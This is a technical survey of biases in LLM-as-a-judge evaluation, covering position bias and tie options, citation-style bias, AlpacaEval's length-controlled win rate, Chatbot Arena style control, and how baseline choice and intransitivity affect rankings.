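Forcing a judge to choose between two equally good answers invites position bias, so an obvious fix is to allow ties. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four open models summarised each article, giving 1,200 pairs of summaries, all of nearly equal length so that length could not decide the result. Four judges read every pair in both orders, once with the article before the summaries and once with it after them.

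When a judge must pick a winner in both orders, it either chooses the same summary twice or reverses its choice. Reversal rates ranged from 24% to 53%. An "equal" option adds two outcomes: a one-sided tie, where the judge answers "equal" in only one order, and a stable tie, where it does so in both. The table gives each outcome as a percentage of pairs.

| Judge | Article position | Reversals, forced choice | Reversals with "equal" | One-sided ties | Stable ties | Consistent winners |
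|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | before | 28.0 | 24.0 | 13.7 | 5.2 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | after | 45.9 | 42.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 27.1 | 12.8 | 26.4 | 12.6 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | after | 48.6 | 32.3 | 24.8 | 4.9 | 37.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | before | 25.2 | 14.3 | 24.2 | 8.1 | 53.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | after | 23.7 | 18.1 | 13.3 | 2.8 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 53.2 | 69.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |
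| DeepSeek-V3.1 | after | 32.7 | 30.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.2 |

Offering "equal" on its own did little for consistency. Reversals fell in seven of the eight settings, but one-sided ties, where the judge answers "equal" in one order and picks a winner in the other, are contradictions too. When Zarei and colleagues added them to the reversals, total disagreement rose in six settings. Counting the two equally is a little harsh, because a one-sided tie is a milder contradiction than two opposite winners. If a one-sided tie counts as half a reversal, disagreement rises in four settings and falls in four.

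Under the MT-Bench rule, a pair counts as a tie unless the same answer wins in both orders. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, the share of tied pairs rises from 27% to 52%, even though its reversals fell by half. Averaging the two verdicts loses less information, because a pair with a tie in one order and a winner in the other still counts partly as a win or a loss.

Offering a judge the option to answer "equal" can change its verdicts even when it almost never uses that option. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "equal" on only one of its 2,400 pairs, yet with the article first, its reversals rose from 53% to 70%. The new wording strengthened its preference for the first summary, which it chose in 84.5% of verdicts, up from 75.6%. The judge's settings can also affect how often it answers "equal". In single runs on 50 articles, GPT-OSS-120b did so 12.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 2.3%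 at high effort.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain which pairs a judge reverses. By a standard measure of similarity in meaning, the reversed pairs were only negligibly more alike than the consistent ones. All the pairs were close to paraphrases, though, so the test covered only a narrow range of similarity. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they see little difference in quality. In seven of the eight settings, the judges favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article could turn a preference for the first summary into one for the second.

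A longer procedure did reduce disagreement. Each judge first wrote a separate analysis of each summary's consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. It then compared the two summaries on each criterion and could rate them "equal". Disagreement was 44% to 65% lower than when judges compared the summaries on each criterion without the analysis or the "equal" option.

Much of that consistency comes from ties. Although the judges were instructed to use ties sparingly, 51% to 67% of the comparisons became stable ties and only 9% to 29% had a consistent winner. A judge that always answered "equal" would be perfectly consistent but useless for ranking. GPT-4o-mini came close to being useless for ranking too, because when it named a winner in both orders, it reversed itself 42% to 51% of the time, which is about the rate expected from random choice.

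Whether these stable ties are correct remains open, because the study has no human verdicts.

### TraceJudgeBench: ties from stricter instructions

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, do have human verdicts to compare with. Their benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, tests a bias toward answers that look well sourced. One answer in each pair is plain, while the other displays source titles, citation markers or quoted evidence. Developers often respond to such a bias by telling the judge to ignore presentation. Zhao and colleagues tried five instructions of increasing strictness:

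- Level 0 asks for the better answer overall and allows ties.
- Level 1 adds a warning not to prefer an answer merely because it looks cited.
- Level 2 tells the judge to ignore citation formatting, source labels, length and polish unless they change correctness or add necessary information.
- Level 3 puts correctness first and allows completeness of support or specific reasoning only as a tiebreaker.
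- Level 4 requires a tie whenever both answers reach the same correct result, even if one supports it better.

The benchmark contains two sets of 100 pairs that should be read separately. In the "soft" set, both answers are correct and use the same main evidence, but the cited one is slightly more generic. At level 0, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 50.5% of comparisons, DeepSeek V4-Flash in 24.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10%. All three rates fell to zero at level 1, and at level 3 each judge called a tie at least 98.5% of the time. Those ties look reasonable, since the human annotators also saw a tie in nearly all of these pairs.

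The answers in the "moderate" set differ in quality. For example, both answers to a question about where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled give Coahuila, Mexico, but the cited one leaves out a fact needed to connect the evidence to the question. Two annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 of the 100 pairs. At every level, nearly all of the judges' verdicts were either correct or ties. The table shows the percentage of ties, with the two-step remedy in the last column.

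| Judge | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 98.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 28.5 | 89.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.5 | 3.0 | 17.0 | 21.0 | 85.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 74.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 57.0 | 48.0 | 3.5 |

The jump at level 4 is the least interesting result, because the instruction there requires the judge to call a tie. Levels 2 and 3 are more worrying. Level 3 explicitly allows the judge to prefer the better-supported answer, yet Claude tied in 28.5% of comparisons and Gemma in 57%. People also saw a tie in about 12% of the pairs Claude tied at level 3, hardly more than the 9% expected if Claude had assigned ties at random.

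Such ties can change a ranking because they lower the win rate for some kinds of improvement more than others. Suppose system P supports its answers better than the baseline on every prompt, while system Q is right and the baseline wrong on 90% of prompts, with the reverse on the other 10%. At level 0, Claude would give P a win rate of about 100% and Q about 90%. At level 3, Claude's ties would reduce P to about 86%, putting it below Q even though both systems' answers were the same as before. Q would stay near 90% because the commercial judges mostly kept recognising correct answers under strict instructions.

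The two-step remedy, which Zhao and colleagues call TRACE, separates presentation from content before any comparison. In the first call, the judge converts both answers into records with fixed fields: the final answer, supporting facts, reasoning links, missing support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. The records omit source titles and citation markers. In the second call, the judge compares only the records. With TRACE, all five judges chose the better answer in at least 96.5% of comparisons on the moderate set. TRACE costs five to six times as much as a single call, or about $20 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5.

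That success rate probably overstates how well the method works. The worse answers in this set all leave out or weaken a step, and the record has a field for that, so the first call can do much of the judging. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate the contributions of the method's two steps. The level 1 warning is more practical for many leaderboards. On these two sets, it eliminated wins for the cited answer in the soft pairs and created few ties in the moderate ones.

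### From single verdicts to rankings

A high reversal rate doesn't by itself mean that order will change a ranking. If one system's summary always comes first, its win rate exceeds what it would get in second place by the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first summary in both orders, minus the share on which it picks the second in both. In the forced-choice data of Zarei and colleagues, these shares are 52% and 1% for DeepSeek with the article first, so a fixed order could move a win rate by 51 points. GPT-OSS-120b with the article last reverses almost a quarter of its verdicts, but its shares are 11% and 12%, so a fixed order would move a win rate by only one point.

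Gondara and colleagues encountered the harmful case in a round robin that compared every pair of candidate answers to a prompt once, always showing the one listed earlier first. The first candidate on the list was therefore shown first in all its comparisons, and the last was always shown second. Listing order was almost unrelated to quality. Yet among prompts with four candidates, DeepSeek V4-Flash ranked the last-listed answer top in 44.6% of cases, and Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, ranked the first-listed answer top in 67.5%. Without position bias, each figure would be about 25%. If a leaderboard listed its systems in the same order for every prompt, this bias would directly affect their scores.

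Order also matters when a judge scores one answer at a time using a rubric that describes what each score means. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) changed only the order of the score descriptions. Six open models scored four candidate answers per prompt, ten times with the descriptions in their usual order and ten times in orders that put each score in each position equally often. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Kendall's τ between the two rankings averaged 0.65 to 0.85.

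Ties are a likely cause of these changes. When a judge scores the answers repeatedly in the usual order, it mostly gives the same whole-number scores, so several answers can share first place. Averaging over different orders gives fractions that separate them. In Gondara and colleagues' data, a scale of 1 to 5 left the top score tied on 60% to 66% of prompts. Position bias is probably not the main cause, because GPT-OSS-120b had almost no preference for any place in the list, yet its top answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Whatever its cause, the instability affects anyone who picks one answer per prompt. It matters less for leaderboards, where many of these changes would cancel out over hundreds of prompts.

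Comparing every system with one baseline is safer than a fixed-order round robin, but it can still misrank the baseline. If the baseline always comes second, every system gets the same advantage or disadvantage in the model of Cai and colleagues, so the systems keep their order while the baseline moves up or down among them. A new system could then appear to beat the baseline only because of answer order. No analysis can correct this afterwards, because the order effect and the baseline's strength enter every comparison together. Judging some of the pairs in both orders makes it possible to estimate the two separately.

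## Length control: AlpacaEval's corrected win rate

If a judge favours long answers, a system that writes at length has an advantage across prompts, even when the benchmark judges each pair in both orders. To correct for this, AlpacaEval fits a regression to the judge's verdicts and estimates the win rate each system would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's. On the March 2024 leaderboard, the correction moved the systems in second, third and fourth place down to tenth, eleventh and twelfth.

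### A win rate made of probabilities

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which its developers chose to resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot from Stanford. Version 1 compared every system with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. Tatsu Lab, the Stanford group behind the benchmark, lists GPT-4, Claude and ChatGPT as judges for that version on its *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*. In version 2, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge.

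A program puts the two answers in random order, and the judge gives a probability that the system's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities over the 805 prompts. The software's documentation, Tatsu Lab's *alpaca eval*, lists this weighted judge as the default for version 2.

The weighting can change a ranking when many of the judge's probabilities are near 0.5. Suppose the judge gives system A a 0.60 probability of beating the baseline on every prompt, and gives system B 0.95 on 40% of prompts and 0.45 on the rest. Counting each prompt as a full win or loss would give A a win rate of 100% and B 40%, but averaging the probabilities gives A 60% and B 65%. Tie rules also matter much less, because a near-tie gets a probability close to 0.5 and so adds about half a point anyway.

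### Why length needed a correction

Padding easily misled some early judges. When Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with repeated lists, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time.

AlpacaEval's developers knew that length influenced the verdicts but did not correct for it at first, because people had shown similar preferences in the data they examined. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) that this became harder to defend once the benchmark was a public leaderboard, because model developers could then gain places by making their systems wordier. In their tests, telling GPT-4 Turbo to give as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50.0% to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

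### The regression, term by term

For one prompt, Dubois and colleagues model the judge's preference as:

P(judge prefers the system) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + φL + ψγ)))

The sum in the exponent is in log-odds, the scale of Bradley–Terry strengths. It has three terms:

- θ is the system's general advantage over the baseline.
- φL is the effect of length. L equals tanh(d/s), where d is the length of the system's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of d over the prompts. The tanh function flattens large differences: L is 0.76 when d is one standard deviation, 0.96 when it is two, and never reaches 1. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts on this system follow length.
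- ψγ is the effect of the prompt. The baseline might be much better at coding than at other tasks, for instance, and γ captures how hard each prompt is for it. The coefficient ψ measures how closely the system's results follow that difficulty.

A joint regression over all systems first estimates γ for each prompt, with ψ held at 1. A separate regression for each system then estimates its θ, φ and ψ, so adding a new system does not change any published score.

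To get the corrected score, the program sets L to zero on every prompt, recalculates the probabilities and averages them. The baseline still scores 50% against itself, and swapping the system with the baseline still turns a score of 45% into 55%. Simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, usually lose these properties.

Suppose that on a typical prompt a system has a quality term of −0.2 (θ and ψγ combined) and a length term of +0.6. They sum to 0.4, which gives a raw win rate of 59.9%. Removing the length term leaves −0.2, which gives a corrected win rate of 45.0%, so the system drops from above the baseline to below it. A second system with a quality term of 0 and a length term of −0.3 rises from 42.6% to 50.0% and overtakes the first.

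The method needs the length difference between a system's answers and the baseline's to vary from prompt to prompt. If the system's answers were always longer by the same large amount, L would be constant, and the regression could not separate the effect of length from the system's general advantage. Data from *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) show this risk. The study had GPT-4 Turbo answer the 805 prompts in five length ranges. The baseline's answers, from the same model, average 364 words.

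| Requested length | Average words | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 words | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The correction works well over the first four ranges, shrinking a spread of 50 points to about 10. In the last range, the corrected score drops by 18 points while the raw score drops by 4. Some of the drop may be real, since Hu and colleagues observe that very long answers lose consistency. But the corrected score of 36.2% is probably unreliable, because nearly all of these answers are far longer than the baseline's and the regression has to extrapolate to answers of similar length, which are rare in its data.

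Setting a term to zero also creates an opportunity for cheating. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where GPT-4 had done much better than the baseline at about the same length. The altered answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%. A plain version of the regression attributed the losses to short length and raised the score to 25.9%. Adding a mild penalty on large values of φ reduced the corrected score to 12.2%, still 8.5 points above the raw win rate, and hardly affected systems with unaltered answers. A simpler method averages the win rate over prompts where the system's answer is longer than the baseline's and prompts where it is shorter. It would have given the altered answers a score of 40.8%.

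### The leaderboard of March 2024

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction against the Chatbot Arena ranking of the time. Over 38 models, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07). The figure also depends on which models are compared. In *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, reported only 0.91 over 20 top models. That was about the same as for MT-Bench and below the 0.94 for Arena-Hard, the benchmark LMSYS was introducing. A lower figure is to be expected among top models because they are mostly close in strength.

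The second test was whether instructions to be brief or verbose still moved the scores. Relative to each system's average score, the spread across the two instructions and the standard prompt fell from about 25% to 10%. Most of the absolute improvement came from two of the six systems. The table shows how many points higher each system scored when told to be verbose than when told to be concise:

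| System | Gap in raw win rate | Gap in corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41.4 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.2 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The gap narrowed only a little for the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and it grew slightly for the two weakest systems. The corrected ranking also depends somewhat on the prompt. Mixtral (23.0%) ranks above the older GPT-4 (21.6%) and Claude 2.1 (18.2%) when all three are brief, but below both under the standard prompt.

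The effect on the leaderboard itself was large. These rows come from the corrected top 15, with average lengths in characters:

| System | Length | Raw win rate | Corrected | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | 7 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 1,365 | 23.6 | 38.1 | 11 | 3 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | 17 | 7 |
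| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 29 | 9 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | 2 | 10 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 3 | 11 |
| PairRM-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 | 4 | 12 |
| Mistral Medium | 1,500 | 21.9 | 28.6 | 13 | 13 |

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, the biggest rise among the 20 rows that Dubois and colleagues print. Mistral Medium gained almost seven points but kept its rank because the models ranked near it gained too. Guanaco-13B lost half a point and fell 12 places because scores at the bottom of the leaderboard are close together.

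Of the 105 pairs among the corrected top 15, 38 are in the opposite order in the raw ranking, a Kendall's τ of 0.28. The three systems that write longer answers than the baseline account for 24 of those reversals. The ranking of all 120 or so systems probably changed much less, since most pairs in it are further apart, but people read leaderboards for the top places.

Dubois and colleagues point out that open models tuned on preference data lost the most from length control, which fits the idea that their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. The developers may not have done so on purpose, because training on preferences tends to lengthen answers by itself. Hu and colleagues found that the preferred answers were generally the longer ones in the 14 preference datasets they examined.

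### Longer, or just fuller?

A long answer may be long because it has more in it, and a correction that removes the effect of length would then remove some of the quality as well. Hu and colleagues build this objection into a model of what judges reward:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, and it grows with the number of words.

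They tested the model by changing how GPT-4 Turbo answered. Pasting the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also did badly. Asking for comprehensive detail produced answers that beat ordinary ones, which in turn beat concise ones. This judge therefore mostly rewards the content of the extra words, which is consistent with GPT-4's resistance to padded lists.

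More information can also mislead a judge. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examines judges of answers about images, where the more informative answer is sometimes the wrong choice. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when it was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, but their accuracy fell to just above guessing when the researchers raised that share to half. So a judge that responds to content and not to length can still be biased.

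Hu and colleagues also collected human judgments from 25 professionals and researchers with expertise in language models, five of whom compared each portion of the answers with the baseline's. They then repeated the exercise with a baseline of matching length, a design they call AdapAlpaca. It compares each answer with whichever of the five GPT-4 Turbo answers falls in the same 200-word length range. The table shows win rates for answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote under three instructions, the last of which asks for detail, relevance and logic together.

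| Instruction | People | Judge, raw | Judge, corrected | People, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B also answered under the same three instructions, making nine sets of answers. Across all nine, the raw win rate differs from people's verdicts by 3.9 points on average, and the corrected win rate differs by 13.6. Hu and colleagues conclude that the correction is unreliable, because length matters to people and no later adjustment can undo that.

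But this comparison doesn't test what the correction is for, because someone comparing a 100-word answer with a 364-word one isn't judging which they would prefer at equal length. Dubois and colleagues want to estimate what the judge would prefer if both answers were equally long. They argue that people think of a leaderboard as ranking models, while anyone can change a model's verbosity with one line in the prompt. They list the assumption that users want to know this preference as a limitation.

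Human verdicts at matched length are a fairer test, and the corrected win rate differs from them by 8.3 points on average. The largest errors are on the concise answers from Llama and Qwen. Their corrected win rates are 25.7% and 31.0%, but human judges gave them only 7.2% and 8.6%, even against a baseline of similar length. The correction therefore overrates at least some short answers. Matching is also imperfect because, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, a word limit may change the quality of the baseline's answer.

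The correction affects the ranking much less than these gaps suggest. The nine sets of answers form 36 pairs, and the raw and corrected scores each reverse one pair relative to people's original verdicts. The raw score reverses two sets that people separated by half a point. The corrected score makes a more serious mistake, ranking GPT-4 Turbo's detailed answers above its answers that were also relevant and logical, which people preferred by five points. Much of this ranking is easy to get right, because three of the nine sets are concise answers that lose heavily under every measure.

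Matched baselines can also show how much of a training method's gain comes from length. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It lengthened the average answer of the 70-billion-parameter TÜLU 2, an open model, from 184 words to 267 and raised its raw win rate by 8.3 points. The gain was 7.0 points against baselines of matching length. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 4.7 points in raw win rate and 3.2 against matched baselines. Most of the improvement therefore remains after matching for length, but raw win rates would have understated a rival method that did not lengthen answers, relative to DPO, by a point or more.

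### Style control on Arena

People who vote on Arena also tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, applied the same idea to human votes by adding style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)))

The four z values are the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists, and the c values measure how much each difference sways voters. Each difference is divided by the total for both answers, so a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens and as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. A model's controlled strength is its θ from this fit.

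AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each system, while Arena estimates one set of style effects from all votes. A model whose answers hardly vary in length is therefore less of a problem for Arena, because it can estimate the length effect from votes on other models. This assumes that style affects voters equally whichever models they are comparing.

Length had by far the largest effect, well ahead of formatting. Under style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Li and colleagues caution, as Hu and colleagues do about AlpacaEval, that the analysis is observational and that a worked explanation on a reasoning question, for example, could make an answer both longer and better.

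Style control came four months after AlpacaEval's correction, so the human ranking behind the 0.98 correlation still reflected voters' preference for length. If the correction improved the judge's agreement even with those voters, the raw scores probably favored long answers more than the voters did.

Arena has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models by the same method. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the control. In August 2025, LMArena made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search because style seemed to affect voters differently there than in chat. LMArena (2025) found that the size of the style effects in its text votes was fairly stable between April and July 2025.

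The same regression can control for other influences. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an experimental version that adds emoji and the emotional tone of the answer. In May 2026 the company began counting votes from battles that interrupt an ordinary chat with one model. These votes favoured the answer on the left and any model from the same developer as the one that wrote the earlier turns. The company now includes a term for each of these biases when it fits its text, vision, search and document rankings.

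### Single verdicts and other biases

AlpacaEval's correction changes a system's score but not the 805 verdicts behind it, so any preference the judge showed for a rambling answer is still in the data. The correction doesn't help developers who use the verdicts to choose training examples or to find the prompts where their system does badly.

Length control leaves other biases uncorrected. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding terms for them to the regression, which should work for a feature such as list use, because it varies between answers. It can't work in the same way for self-preference, because GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline in every comparison. Any bias towards its own answers is therefore constant, like the effect of a fixed answer order, so it ends up in θ and can only be measured with a second judge.

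## Baseline choice: AlpacaEval with each model as the baseline

AlpacaEval compares every system with GPT-4 Turbo. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested how much this choice of baseline matters. They compared 20 models with one another on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, then ranked them 20 times, using a different model as the baseline each time. Only four models kept the same place in every ranking. On average, 61% of the models kept their place between any two rankings.

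### Twenty rankings from one matrix

The judge for the full comparison was the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, with AlpacaEval's usual instructions. It judged each pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four resulting probabilities. Comparing all 190 pairs of models took about 612,000 judgments. The researchers also tried a weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on four groups of three models.

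Each column of the results matrix holds all the win rates against one baseline, so sorting a column ranks the models for that baseline. The table shows part of the matrix that Xu and colleagues published, with win rates in percent and ranks in brackets. An equals sign marks a tie in the rounded win rates.

| System | vs Yi-Large | vs GPT-4 Turbo | vs Claude 3 Opus | vs GPT-4 (March 2023) | vs Vicuna-13B |
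|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 (2) | 50 (2=) | 68 (3) | 76 (3) | 93 (4=) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31 (5) | 38 (5) | 63 (5) | 68 (5) | 94 (3) |
| Yi-34B | 24 (8) | 28 (7=) | 50 (7=) | 55 (7=) | 88 (10=) |
| Mistral Medium | 20 (11) | 23 (11) | 39 (13=) | 44 (14) | 87 (12=) |
| Llama 3 8B | 17 (14) | 21 (13=) | 41 (12) | 48 (12) | 86 (14) |
| Gemini Pro | 16 (15) | 18 (15) | 37 (15) | 40 (15) | 79 (18=) |
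| Claude 2 | 14 (16) | 17 (16) | 29 (17=) | 36 (16=) | 82 (15=) |

No model moves more than four places across the 20 rankings. Gemini Pro is 15th with every baseline except Vicuna, where it is 18th or 19th. Mistral Medium is three places above Llama 3 8B when Yi-Large is the baseline and two places below it when the baseline is the March 2023 GPT-4. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo swap second place depending on the baseline. GPT-4o leads by 68% to 67% with Llama 3 70B as the baseline, while GPT-4 Turbo leads by 72% to 68% with Claude 3 Opus. The four models that never move must be Yi-Large (first), the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo (fourth), Llama 3 70B (sixth) and Vicuna (last), because all the others change places in the printed win rates.

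The share of models that keep their exact place is a strict measure, since one model that drops three places moves three others up. Counting reversed pairs makes the changes look smaller. Between 4 and 13 of the 190 pairs are reversed between the rankings based on GPT-4 Turbo and on the March 2023 GPT-4, depending on how ties caused by rounding are resolved, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.86 to 0.96.

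### Two ways to measure intransitivity

A judge's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, the preferences form a cycle and no ranking can fit all three. A judge that picked winners at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples.

Xu and colleagues' first measure counts the prompts on which the judge's three pairwise verdicts on three systems fit no ranking. They treated an averaged probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. Three comparisons can then come out in 27 ways. Fourteen of these fit no ranking, but only two are cycles, and the other 12 involve ties. For example, the judge may call A and B a tie, and B and C a tie, yet prefer A to C. That can be reasonable if two small differences add up to a visible one. Definitions vary, and *TrustJudge* (2025) calls a triple circular even when its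 third comparison is only a tie.

The table shows the two kinds of failure separately, as percentages of prompts. The "cycles" columns come from a second count without the tie band, in which any probability above 50% is a win.

| Systems compared | GPT-4 Turbo, no ranking fits | GPT-4 Turbo, cycles | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no ranking fits | GPT-3.5 Turbo, cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (all far apart) | 4.0 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
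| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 6.0 | 1.2 | 22.5 | 0.2 |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (first two close) | 4.0 | 1.0 | 22.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 of March 2023 (all close) | 8.5 | 2.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo is least consistent when all three systems are close. Xu and colleagues also conclude that the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is less transitive, but the difference comes mostly from ties. GPT-3.5 Turbo tends to pick an answer by its position, so when the two orders are averaged, around 60% of its verdicts land near 50%, which is close to a tie. Its rate of true cycles is about as low as GPT-4 Turbo's.

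Position bias also affects GPT-4 Turbo. When the three systems were close, it gave inconsistent verdicts on 68 prompts, and on 67 of those the order of the answers changed its preference in at least one pair. Judging in both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer inconsistent triples than choosing an order at random. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict made it more consistent between orders but raised the number of inconsistent triples from 68 to 153. Using a checklist of criteria lowered the number only to 64.

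The second measure compares the judge's probabilities with what the Bradley–Terry model predicts. In that model, log-odds add up along a chain. If s(A,B) is the log-odds that A beats B, then:

P(A beats C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A,B) + s(B,C))))

Xu and colleagues predict each of the three probabilities from the other two, then average the Jensen–Shannon divergence between prediction and observation. This standard distance between probability distributions is zero when they match. For GPT-4 Turbo, the average rises from 0.112 when the systems are far apart to 0.143 when they are close. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it stays around 0.26.

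This measure detects failures that produce no cycle, but it also penalises verdicts that are consistent with a ranking. If a judge gives A a 90% chance against B and B a 90% chance against C, the model predicts 98.8% for A against C. A judge that also gave A 90% against C would count as deviating, although its three preferences are consistent with the order A, B, C.

The same prediction works for whole models. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o scores 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4 Turbo should also score 68% against Opus. It actually scores 72%.

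### Rankings can change without any cycle

With double judging, Xu and colleagues found no cycles between whole models in the matrix. The ranking still depends on the baseline because it uses the size of each win rate, while cycles depend only on which model wins each head-to-head comparison.

Suppose systems A and B are each compared with a strong baseline S and a weak baseline W. On 60% of prompts, the answers from best to worst are A, S, B, W. On the other 40%, they are S, B, W, A. The judge always picks the better answer.

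| Baseline | A's win rate | B's win rate | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 60% | 0% | A |
| W | 60% | 100% | B |

A beats each of the other models on 60% of prompts, S always beats B and W, and B always beats W, so there is no cycle. A still ranks below B when W is the baseline, because A's answers are either the best or the worst of the four, and an excellent answer counts no more than one that is just better than W's.

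The judge in this example is also transitive on every prompt. Systems of uneven quality are therefore enough to make a ranking change with the baseline. Such a change doesn't show that the judge has incoherent preferences, although Xu and colleagues present it as a consequence of intransitive judging. The example does violate the Bradley–Terry model, under which the stronger of two systems has the higher win rate against every baseline.

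The matrix seems to contain a milder case. Yi-34B leads Qwen1.5-72B by one to three points against each of the five strongest baselines, but trails it by one to three points against eight of the nine weakest. We would expect this pattern if Yi-34B's answers varied more in quality.

Even a cycle between whole models would not prove that the judge is incoherent, because combining several consistent orders can produce a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this classic result from voting theory. If a third of prompts give the order A > B > C, another third B > C > A and the rest C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two thirds of prompts.

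### How much could be sampling error?

A win rate varies less when it averages the judge's probabilities than when it counts single-letter verdicts. Based on the distribution Xu and colleagues plot for closely matched systems, a win rate near 50% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.2 points with probabilities and 1.8 with verdicts. With probabilities, the difference between two systems' win rates would have a standard error of about 1.7 points if their errors were independent.

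Many of the models are closer than that. With GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline, nine of the 19 gaps between neighbours are one point or less in the printed figures. If the true gap is one point, two separate sets of 805 prompts would order the pair differently about 40% of the time. About four swaps among those nine pairs would move about eight models and leave 60% in place, close to the 61% that Xu and colleagues found between baselines.

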